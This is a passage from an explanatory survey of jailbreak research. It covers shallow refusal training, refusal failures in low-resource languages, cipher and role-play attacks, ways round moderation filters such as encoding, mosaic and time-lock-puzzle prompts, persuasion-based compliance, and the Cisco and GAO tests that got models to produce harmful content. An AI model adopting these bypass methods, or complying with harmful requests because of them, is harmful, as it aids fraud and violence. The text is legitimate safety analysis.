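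Qi and colleagues wrote 256 unnatural examples of a kind that ordinary training lacks, in which a harmful answer stops partway and turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these, mixed with harmless material to preserve its other abilities. Attacks that forced the opening of the model's answer then succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time. General helpfulness fell slightly, with the model winning 49.5% of comparisons against an older model, down from 51.8%. The training helped less against an automated search for meaningless strings to add to the prompt, which had worked on 36.5% of the instructions and still worked on 18.4%.

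*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that under a standard training method, the suppression of unsafe text still fades after the opening of a reply. Training in stages made this suppression 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and the 100th token, and the resulting models resisted forced openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful reply gets longer, the model's internal activity marks it as harmful more and more clearly. A model can therefore continue a harmful reply even when it contains the information that the reply is harmful. The signal is strong when researchers insert into the reply the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and weak in the words of the reply itself.

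### Why a refusal fails to carry over into another language

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models in their translation study. They averaged a model's internal activity over harmful requests and subtracted its average over harmless ones. The result is a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and the further a state lies along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. When they removed the direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests, refusals nearly disappeared in the other languages too. The model evidently doesn't have a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

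This refines the idea of mismatched generalization. The model has a refusal mechanism that would work in Yoruba, but harmful requests in Yoruba fail to trigger it. Wang and colleagues think that the model separates harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, Llama 3.1 scores 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

Poor separation can't be the whole explanation, though. In their own results, Yoruba scores 0.32, better than German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba requests and only 3.5% of the German ones. *Minionese*, a benchmark of 18 languages, proposes an explanation that fits Yoruba better. It describes the refusal mechanism as "intact but untriggered" in languages with little training data. Harmful requests in these languages produce internal activity that points away from the refusal direction, so they barely activate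 it, however distinct they may be from harmless requests.

If so, a developer may not need to teach refusal again in every language. In principle, getting the model to represent a harmful request the same way in every language would be enough.

### Would larger models solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not stop jailbreaks. A larger model with the same training objective has the same conflict between objectives, and refusal training must also cover each ability the model gains. Their results were mixed. Requests encoded in Base64 worked only on the stronger models, but one role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 more safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

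Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned models of very different sizes for simple classification tasks, without any safety training, and attacked them with automatically generated strings. An attack succeeded if it made a model misjudge an example it had previously got right. When the task was judging whether film reviews were positive, the success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. When the task was spotting spam, one model was easier to fool than another despite being more than 50 times as large. In a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

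Chat models with prior safety training behaved more consistently. Howe and colleagues took forbidden questions that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models refused, added an attack, and had GPT-4o judge whether the models now answered. The attack worked less often on larger models. They think this is because larger models learn more from each example of an attack. Attackers still had the advantage, since they could keep their success rate steady while increasing their computing power more slowly than the defender, but the advantage shrank as models grew.

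*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports a similar trend for attacks written by other AI models. Across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, more capable targets were harder to jailbreak and more capable attackers were better at jailbreaking. Success depended on the gap in capability between the two. The study predicts that a human attacker, whose ability stays fixed, will succeed less often as targets become more capable. However, a human attacker can use a newer model to help.

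Some results for small models are the opposite. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that two attack methods that use readable language tended to succeed more often on the larger of these models (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50). The proposed reason is that the larger models understood the attacks better, which is also the explanation Wei and colleagues gave for Base64.

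So the claim is literally true, because without safety training a larger model isn't reliably harder to jailbreak. But developers of chat models don't rely on size alone, and with safety training a larger model usually is harder to jailbreak. A complicated jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task it has been tricked into doing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. A successful bypass of a stronger model may therefore be rarer but more useful to the person who manages it.

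### Training models to reason about the rules

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a different kind of refusal training for its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) gives two reasons why older models failed: they had to answer immediately, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples because they were not trained on the rules themselves.

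The new method starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. OpenAI gives the model prompts together with the relevant part of the written safety policy, and the model produces replies whose reasoning refers to that policy. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the prompts and replies, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the policy.

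In 2023, GPT-4 mostly failed to make sense of ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher (62% of its replies were unclear), and Wei and colleagues suggested that a successor able to read it would have one more weakness. But in OpenAI's main example, o1, a later reasoning model, refuses a ROT13 request for advice on keeping payments hidden from the police. It deciphers the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and goes through the policy before refusing.

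OpenAI chose that single example, but the principle is sound. Deciphering the request turns a strange input into an ordinary one, which the model's refusal training does cover. Reasoning may also help with competing objectives, because the model can recall the rules before it writes the opening the attacker asked for. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, so the improvement didn't come from general caution. Outside evidence partly supports this. *MetaCipher* (2025) found that all but one of the reasoning models it tested resisted encoded requests much better than other models, though none resisted them completely.

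OpenAI didn't publish its training data, so academic groups have built their own versions. *STAR-1* (2025) uses about 1,000 examples, sorted into eight categories with a written policy for each. Many lists of harms still have no obvious place for phishing, and *STAR-1* files a request for a deceptive email to steal someone's bank details under privacy.

The results with open models are more modest than OpenAI's. According to *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), training a model to reason about harmless problems can weaken its refusals. A small amount of reasoning about safety reverses much of this weakening. It also helps against several known attacks, but less against a large and varied collection of jailbreaks.

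Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on policy reasoning written by seven stronger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, sometimes after the right kind of reasoning. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight replies to each harmful prompt, the models answered safely more than half the time on many of the prompts they had answered unsafely on a single try.

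They also found that the unsafe replies were the ones closest to what the base model would have written. They cut the attack success rate by between 28% and 35% on average across three sets of jailbreaks by choosing, from eight replies, the one whose internal state least resembled the base model's. The base model's behavior therefore remains after training, as it did in Llama 2. Their student models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from other models' reasoning, so the finding may not hold as strongly for the largest commercial systems.

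Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. In an experiment from *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), researchers asked a harmless question but inserted a harmful one, with a short jailbreak, into the model's chain of thought. The smallest model in each family resisted best. Ordinary users can't write into a chatbot's reasoning, but they can try to steer it from the prompt. In tests for *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026), attacks that presented a harmful goal as a series of legitimate reasoning steps succeeded almost every time against reasoning models without added protection. Because the model continues its chain of thought as it would any other text, an attacker who can influence the early steps has some influence over the conclusion.

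## Why separate text classifiers miss harmful exchanges

A moderation classifier doesn't write replies, so a prompt that makes the model unlikely to refuse doesn't necessarily affect the classifier's score. But the classifier is often a smaller network than the model, and it may see only one message of a long conversation. Neither can observe what the user does with the reply.

Suppose a user spends several messages describing a novel about a swindler, then asks for the next page. An input classifier scores only the latest message, which looks harmless. The model reads the whole conversation and writes the swindler's letter. An output classifier scores only the letter, which looks like business correspondence, so the user gets a fraudulent email even though nothing has malfunctioned.

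ChatGPT's checks worked roughly like this in late 2023. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, found that it flagged prompts and replies independently of each other. A flagged text got either an orange warning or a red notice that hid it. ChatGPT still answered prompts it had flagged, and it hid a reply only after writing it out in full. Judging the two separately loses information, since a one-word reply may be harmless or not depending on the question. (Some newer classifiers read the prompt and the reply together.)

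### Disguised requests before GPT-4

About two months before GPT-4 came out, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's filters on ChatGPT and related models in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. They wrote five scenarios for each of five malicious uses. They counted a request as passing only if it triggered neither the input nor the output filter and the model gave a useful reply. They then changed the form of the requests but kept the meaning, for instance by disguising or separating suspicious words or adding a fictional scenario.

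| Share of five scenarios that passed | Plain request | Restructured request (three methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 100% |
| Conspiracy theories | 0% | 100% |
| Phishing | 60% | 80% to 100% |
| Scams | 100% | 100% |
| Fake product endorsements | 100% | 100% |

The filters stopped every plain request for hate speech but only two of the five for phishing and none for scams, so getting a scam email at the time didn't require a jailbreak. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have considered scams malicious. That fits the published categories of its moderation classifier, which didn't include fraud.

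The filters stopped 12 of the 25 plain requests. Two of the restructuring methods got all 12 through, and the third got 11 through. With so few scenarios, the 100% success rate is only a rough estimate. But Kang and colleagues found every working prompt in fewer than ten attempts, and they say it took no special expertise.

People also rated how convincing the emails were, because the disguises might have made the writing worse. ChatGPT's first emails in five phishing and scam scenarios averaged 4.42 out of 5, compared with 1.94 for those from GPT2-XL, an older model. The raters knew they were judging text for a study, so their ratings don't show how many recipients the emails would have deceived.

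Kang and colleagues estimated that a personalised scam email cost between $0.0064 and $0.016 to generate. The lower figure uses the list price of one OpenAI model, $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, and the higher uses a public estimate of $0.0003 per token for ChatGPT. They based the cost of human writing on the lowest call-centre wage in a 2007 survey, about $1.80 an hour after adjusting for inflation. At that wage, a typical call of three minutes and 20 seconds costs $0.10. A second estimate, from a summarisation task, gave $0.15 to $0.45 per email.

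The $0.016 figure looks too low. At the list price, $0.0064 buys 320 tokens, but at $0.0003 each those tokens would cost $0.096, almost as much as the cheapest human estimate. The list price is a better guide to what an attacker would have paid, and at that price the machine's email cost about a sixteenth as much as the human's. None of these figures includes the work of finding a prompt that gets past the filters, but an attacker does that work once and can then reuse the prompt as a template.

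### A filter weaker than its model

Kang and colleagues explain the bypasses by comparing a chatbot to a computer. A model that follows instructions can join pieces of text, store them under a name and carry out steps in order. A prompt can therefore act as a small program, and often the only way to find out what a program does is to run it. They conclude that a filter is limited in what it can detect from a prompt before the model runs it.

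Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards should be as capable as the model, which they call "safety-capability parity", and they apply this to filters too. If a model can read Base64 and its filter can't, the filter can't recognize harmful content in the encoded request or reply. Human reviewers may also miss it without help. Wei and colleagues expect the gap between models and filters to grow, because a more capable model might be able to hide a message inside text that reads normally. Attackers can also use a model to search for disguises. When Wei and colleagues had models devise disguises, Claude came up with Base64 without being told about it.

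A weak filter could stop the Base64 request by blocking whatever it can't read, but it would also block programmers who paste in encoded data for ordinary reasons. It still wouldn't catch disguises that look like normal prose, such as mild synonyms or a hidden message. The case for parity is strongest against these disguises, because a weak filter can't detect that it is missing anything.

Parity would also be expensive, since it means running a filter as capable as GPT-4 on every message. Wei and colleagues say only that parity "may be necessary", and it can't be sufficient, because GPT-4's own refusals had all of GPT-4's abilities behind them and still failed.

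### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter that judges the meaning of text can be perfect. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem: no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permitted, unless all behaviours are permitted or none are. So no filter can reliably tell whether an arbitrary program that a chatbot reads or writes is malicious. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

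Their other proof covers replies of limited length, and goes like this:

1. The user can tell the model to encode its reply with any reversible rule g, and can decode the result afterwards.
2. If a reply x is forbidden, then g(x) must be forbidden as well, because the user can recover x from it.
3. For any harmless-looking reply y, there is some rule that turns a forbidden reply into y.
4. A filter that sees only y can't tell whether the user has such a rule, so it must forbid y.

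The same reasoning applies to every other reply. The filter must therefore forbid everything, unless it permits everything.

The proof rules out only a filter that never makes a mistake, not one that catches most forbidden replies. The filter in the proof also can't see the prompt, where the user would normally have to explain the rule. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover filters that consider prompts and replies together. They also note that models make mistakes when following complicated rules, although a model that can run code makes fewer.

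A "mosaic" attack needs no encoding. The user asks for several permitted pieces in separate conversations and combines them afterwards. For example, an ordinary-looking company email with an attachment can be combined with two short programs, each with legitimate uses, to make spyware. Even a classifier given a whole conversation would receive only one of the pieces. However, the user has to know how the pieces fit together, so the attack is less useful to a beginner.

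In the most extreme version, the model is allowed only two replies, and the user has it spell out a forbidden text in ones and zeros, one per conversation. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character email would take about 8,000 conversations. Writing the email by hand would be much quicker, and a provider that monitored accounts could easily notice the pattern.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a security problem. Access controls can limit what untrusted users and documents can affect, and monitoring can reveal patterns that no single message contains. A provider could also allow only prompts and replies it had approved in advance, which would be far safer but would turn the model into a large lookup table.

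Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove limits on filters that are much faster than the model they guard. Most practical filters are, because a provider has little reason to run a filter that costs as much as the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a long time to solve but little time to create. Solving theirs means calculating

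r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

for large primes p and q. Whoever made the puzzle knows p and q, and can use them to shorten the calculation. Anyone else must square r and then keep squaring the result, t times in all, and cryptographers believe that extra computers can't speed this up.

An attacker can encrypt a forbidden request so that solving a puzzle decrypts it. To hide the puzzle and the encrypted request, the attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing words partly at random, and uses them in place of the random choices. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a fast filter can't detect that the prompt contains anything hidden.

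This proves that some models can't be protected by fast prompt filters, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 is one of them. Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case.

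Their result about output filters is stronger in one respect because it holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. But it applies only where harm is difficult to recognise from the reply. They point out that an output filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognise.

Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model itself. Their proofs don't rule out safeguards that can inspect the model's parameters and internal activity. But training GPT-4 to refuse was already an attempt to build judgment into the model, and the failures of that training made outside filters attractive. The proofs are a good reason not to depend on an outside filter alone, though they don't show that adding one is useless.

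### The password-reset notice

Even a filter that could interpret everything the model can would have trouble detecting phishing. IT departments regularly send employees notices that their passwords expire on Friday, with a link to renew them. A thief can send the same notice, word for word, with a link to a fake login page. The user may add that link after leaving the chatbot, so the only part that differs never reaches the model or its classifiers.

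Bayes' rule shows why a better classifier wouldn't help:

P(thief | text) = P(text | thief) × P(thief) / P(text)

If thieves are exactly as likely as everyone else to request this notice, then P(text | thief) equals P(text), so reading the request doesn't change the probability that the user is a thief. If one user in 1,000 is a thief, blocking the notice would turn away 999 legitimate users for every thief.

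In practice, thieves and IT departments don't make identical requests. Some thieves say openly what they want, and some scams contain demands that a legitimate sender would hardly ever make, such as asking for credit card details by email. A classifier can use both clues. But a careful attacker can leave them out and make an ordinary request that no refusal training or filter was meant to stop.

*AI safety is not a model property*, an AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes this argument further, claiming that phishing emails "are just regular emails" and that a model could refuse to write them only by refusing to write emails. This conclusion is too strong for crude scams but roughly right for a well-made notice. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), agrees with several of the essay's points but objects to blanket statements,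 because safety measures sometimes make sense inside the model, even if they sometimes make more sense elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence where the email arrives. Defenders there can check the link using email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which the chatbot can't do. They also think reviewing an account afterwards is much easier than judging one request at a time, because the account may contain hundreds of requests and investigators may be able to connect it to an actual attack. An IT department needs password notices for only one company, so an account that requests them for 40 companies deserves a closer look, though it may belong to a firm that trains employees to recognise phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that developers had published too little for outsiders to know how well such monitoring worked.

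### Hateful text, quotation and fiction

Hateful text is easier to recognise than a phishing email because more of the harm is in the words, whereas a phishing email may rely on a fake login page. But people use the same words to report hatred, argue against it or write about it in novels, and some hateful text contains no offensive words.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's. They found that the services often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five missed implicit hate expressed through stereotypes, irony or coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred), slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, and text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people.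 OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

One cause is the training data. Many hateful examples name the groups that are most often targeted, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as evidence of hate. The examples may also come from too few people. Hartmann and colleagues describe one dataset in which a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.

In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI acknowledges the problem with the example of a harmless love story that a classifier might pass if the couple is heterosexual but flag as "unsafe" if the couple is queer. The same classifier might pass a politely worded paragraph of stereotypes about queer people, so both kinds of mistake can harm the people it is supposed to protect.

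Whether text is harmful also depends on where it is used. OpenAI notes that a death threat is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. When it assessed harmful content, it left out the context of use and focused on material that could do harm in any setting.

Mahomed and colleagues ran OpenAI's public moderation classifier on real scripts from 81 popular television shows, and it flagged 69% of them, including half of the shows rated TV-PG, the American rating for programmes that may need parental guidance. Violence was a frequent reason. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from episode summaries, and the classifier flagged 18.6% and 17.2% of those, respectively. These rates may be lower because the models wrote tamer scenes than the professionals did.

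A developer could reduce these errors by teaching the classifier to allow more in fiction, but fictional framing is also one of the oldest jailbreaks. Quotation raises the same difficulty. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that teaching a system to distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it reduces the censorship of counter-speech, but warns that people can hide their real intention behind a quotation. Someone who wants a hateful tirade can say they need one to criticise, and a classifier that lets teachers and campaigners quote such language will probably allow the request.

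## What persistence achieves against current chatbots

A user whose request is refused can reword it and try again. The refusal often helps, because it may reveal which part of the request triggered it. The user changes that part and repeats the process until the model answers or the user gives up. Most jailbreaks come from this kind of search, and Adversa AI's took only a "few tries".

Repeated tries raise the chance of success, as they did with GPT-4's toxic completions. If each try had an independent 3% chance of working, at least one of 50 would succeed about 78% of the time. Real tries aren't independent, because a model that has refused one wording will probably refuse it again. Plain repetition therefore succeeds less often than that, but an attacker who uses each refusal to improve the next try can succeed more often.

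After GPT-4's release, researchers automated much of this search, so the person running an attack doesn't need patience or a talent for wording. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used a model's parameters to calculate which changes to a text would make a forbidden answer more likely, and Chao and colleagues had one model rewrite prompts for another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes both kinds of attack in its tests. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes automated attacks as using two or more AI systems to rephrase a harmful request and judge the results until one gets through.

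### Cisco's tests of 15 models

In May 2026 the technology company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which compares single prompts with longer attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. People can use closed models only through the developer's service. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the strategies were role play, misdirection, splitting a request into parts, reframing it after a refusal, and escalating in small steps.

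Between 2% and 65% of the single prompts succeeded, depending on the model, and between 8% and 88% of the multi-turn attacks did.

| Attack success rate | Single prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
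| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same single-prompt scores, but over several turns GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often.

Conley and Chang counted an attempt as a success if it met the attacker's objective and as a failure if it did not. They took these grades from labels that Cisco's security team had already assigned, and did not recheck them. They do not say how many of the labels came from people and how many from software.

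The multi-turn rate of 24.7% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. There were nearly five attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from about a quarter to all of them. The error margins are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every attack were independent, and attacks within one conversation presumably tend to succeed or fail together.

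Unexpectedly, attacks on the three Nova models had success rates 26 to 35 percentage points lower with several messages than with a single prompt. Persistence can't be the cause, because an attacker who is allowed several messages can always stop after one. With the same goals and prompts, the longer attack should do at least as well, so the two sets of attacks must have differed in some other way. Cisco's team chose many of its prompts for their high success rates, and the Nova models may be weak against some of the single-prompt templates.

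This weakens the comparison for the other models too. If a change of material can lower one model's rate by 35 points, it could also explain some or all of GPT-5.4's 22-point rise. It is less likely to explain the full rise of about 55 points each for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

The two Grok rows make a cleaner comparison because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. This result covers one model from one company, but it fits OpenAI's claim that models refuse more reliably when they can reason before replying. About 12% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against the smaller versions of GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano, half the rate for the full model. This is the reverse of the trend Howe and colleagues found, although OpenAI may have trained the three versions differently.

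Across all the models, role play succeeded most often of the five strategies (29.9%) and small-step escalation least often (20.0%). Role play, the basic idea behind DAN, therefore still worked more than three years after a student posted that prompt on Reddit. Within every strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart, so an attacker would gain more by switching chatbots than by switching strategies. Among the single prompts, requests for hate speech succeeded more often (27.5%) than requests for any other type of content.

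All of these figures come from models tested without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may add, so they mainly measure refusal training. The prompts were also deliberately difficult, and Conley and Chang warn against reading the figures as estimates of how often such attacks succeed in the real world.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells AI Defense, security software for AI systems. In the report, Cisco links to a leaderboard on the product's website and advises companies to commission independent multi-turn tests if a developer won't supply the figures. The choice of difficult prompts and the emphasis on the largest gaps also suit a company that sells protection. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the model that did best over several turns came from Amazon, not Cisco. The five developers did not immediately respond to Cybersecurity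 Dive's requests for comment.

Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the gap between single-prompt and multi-turn rates was larger for developers that publicly emphasised their models' power than for those that emphasised safety. With only five developers in the sample, that could easily be a coincidence.

The most recent models in the test were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic has since released its Fable and Mythos models. According to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, the Trump administration at one point ordered the company to withdraw them over concerns that people could coax the models into revealing security flaws in software.

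### The US government's covert tests

Ordinary chatbot users face classifiers and account penalties as well as the model's refusals. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios involving a violent attack. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), all four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

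Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got around these safeguards on all of them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO does not publish the techniques. It checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* by the technology commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and began with ready-made prompts from academic studies, NIST and the research organisation MITRE. Those prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then succeeded by improvising, basing each new message on the platform's last answer. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours without a result, but needed less than half that time.

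If Brinsa's account is right, the companies had protected their products against the published prompts but not against someone who kept adjusting them. Albert had seen the same pattern with GPT-4 the week it launched.

Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

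Four tests are a very small sample. A similar team with only a 47% chance of success on each platform would still succeed on all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result doesn't prove that such attempts nearly always work. GAO tested only one scenario on each platform and identifies the platforms only by letter, so readers can't use the report to rank the companies. GAO also warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators may have been better at this than the people they pretended to be.

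GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but the platforms assembled it into a plan within hours. GAO thinks this work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The saved effort matters most for someone who lacks the skill or patience to do the research. It matters less for phishing, because a competent writer can produce a fraudulent email in minutes without help.

GAO completed the report in October and released it on 18 November. The four companies largely replied that they were continuing to refine their platforms (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation, said she would hold hearings on AI risks after becoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee in January.

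### Ordinary persuasion

GAO's investigators improvised, so their tests can't show which of their moves worked. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, led from the University of Pennsylvania, that isolated some simple moves. The researchers took seven principles from psychologist Robert Cialdini's book on how people influence one another. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not.

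They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, how to make six regulated substances. With 500 conversations for every combination, this came to

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000 conversations.

Another language model graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance. Its grades agreed fairly well with two human raters' grades (a correlation of about 0.73). In its summary of the study, the team gives one compliance rate for each condition but does not explain how partial compliance counts towards it.

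Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Control prompt | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to something easier first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it too) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority (a respected expert asks) | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
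| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 24% | 31% |

The effect was positive in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant in 19. This consistency is the study's best evidence because the three models come from different companies and had different safety training. Meincke and colleagues caution against using the table to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the prompt.

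Their control prompts support this warning. None used persuasion, yet compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point spread is larger than the 16-point average effect of persuasion, so the choice of neutral wording could matter more than whether the user tried to persuade the model. One of the more successful controls was written like a request from one computer program to another, which may be a case of mismatched generalization.

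Asking again in a new conversation may help as much as persuasion. If a neutral prompt works 35.3% of the time, trying it in two separate conversations would succeed at least once up to 1 − (1 − 0.353)² ≈ 58% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one persuasive prompt. The true figure is lower, because 35.3% is an average over substances that the models readily discussed and others that they mostly refused to discuss.

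Commitment had the largest effect, and it is the only one of the seven that clearly depends on an earlier exchange. The user first asks an easier question about a related substance, and the model answers in full. Meincke and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who have agreed to something small feel bound to be consistent. A simpler possible explanation is that the model carries on in the same way because the conversation now contains a complete answer to a very similar question. Qi and colleagues found this tendency within a single reply.

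Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. They think the most likely reason is that models learn from human text, in which people defer to experts and do favours for relatives, and that human raters then reward replies that seem cooperative. If so, persuasion is a form of competing objectives, because the training that makes a model agreeable also makes it easier to persuade.

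After a pilot study, the team chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always discussed, since a change of wording can't visibly affect a request that always gets the same response. The 35.3% is therefore not a typical rate of compliance with dangerous requests, and persuasion might add far fewer than 16 points to a request that the models refuse almost every time.

An earlier study by the same group, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect. Compliance by GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning, rose from 33.4% to 72.1% across 28,000 conversations. The group concludes that reasoning models are more resistant, and reports that the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the user's flattery. That may be right, but the earlier study also used an easier request, for the model to insult the user, so the smaller effect in 2026 could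 come from the request as well as from the models. Cisco's comparison of Grok with and without reasoning is better evidence of whether reasoning makes models more resistant.

### Why success rates from different studies don't compare

GPT-5.4 complied with 2.7% of Cisco's single prompts, while GPT-5 mini and two other models complied with 35.3% of the Pennsylvania group's neutral prompts. These rates can't be compared directly, because Cisco used adversarial prompts on many subjects, whereas the Pennsylvania group asked only about substances it had chosen because they drew mixed responses.

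The unit of counting can change a result even more. According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. GAO counted whole tests, and by that measure the safeguards failed on ChatGPT and the other three platforms. Both results can be correct, because an attacker can combine many acceptable answers with a few bad ones and needs only one successful search.

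*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* separates two kinds of problem. Researchers may be measuring different things, for instance when one team allows a single attempt per request and another allows ten and keeps the best. They may also be measuring the same thing inaccurately. Stating how attempts are counted helps with the first problem but does not correct inaccurate grades.

Attacks also come in variants. A cipher attack can use different ciphers, and an attack that uses a model to rewrite prompts can allow different numbers of rewrites. Researchers often report the variant that worked best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the best results of two attacks may not be comparable, because one attack may work in almost any variant and the other in only one. Papers also rarely report which requests each variant succeeded on. Suppose two variants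 each succeed on 40% of requests. If they succeed on the same requests, trying both still gets 40%, but if they succeed on entirely different ones, trying both gets 80%. A persistent attacker would want to know the combined rate, which can't be calculated from the two separate rates.

The graders cause the most stubborn difficulty. Suppose a judge, human or automated, recognises a share *t* of the truly harmful answers and wrongly marks a share *f* of the harmless ones as harmful. If the true success rate is *s*, the study will report

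s × t + (1 − s) × f

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 20% of the time, and a judge recognises 90% of those answers from either model. If the judge also marks 5% of the first model's harmless answers as harmful, the study reports a rate of 22% for that model. If the second model hedges a lot, and the judge marks 20% of its harmless answers as harmful, the study reports 34%. The second model then looks about 50% more vulnerable than the first, although the two are equally safe.

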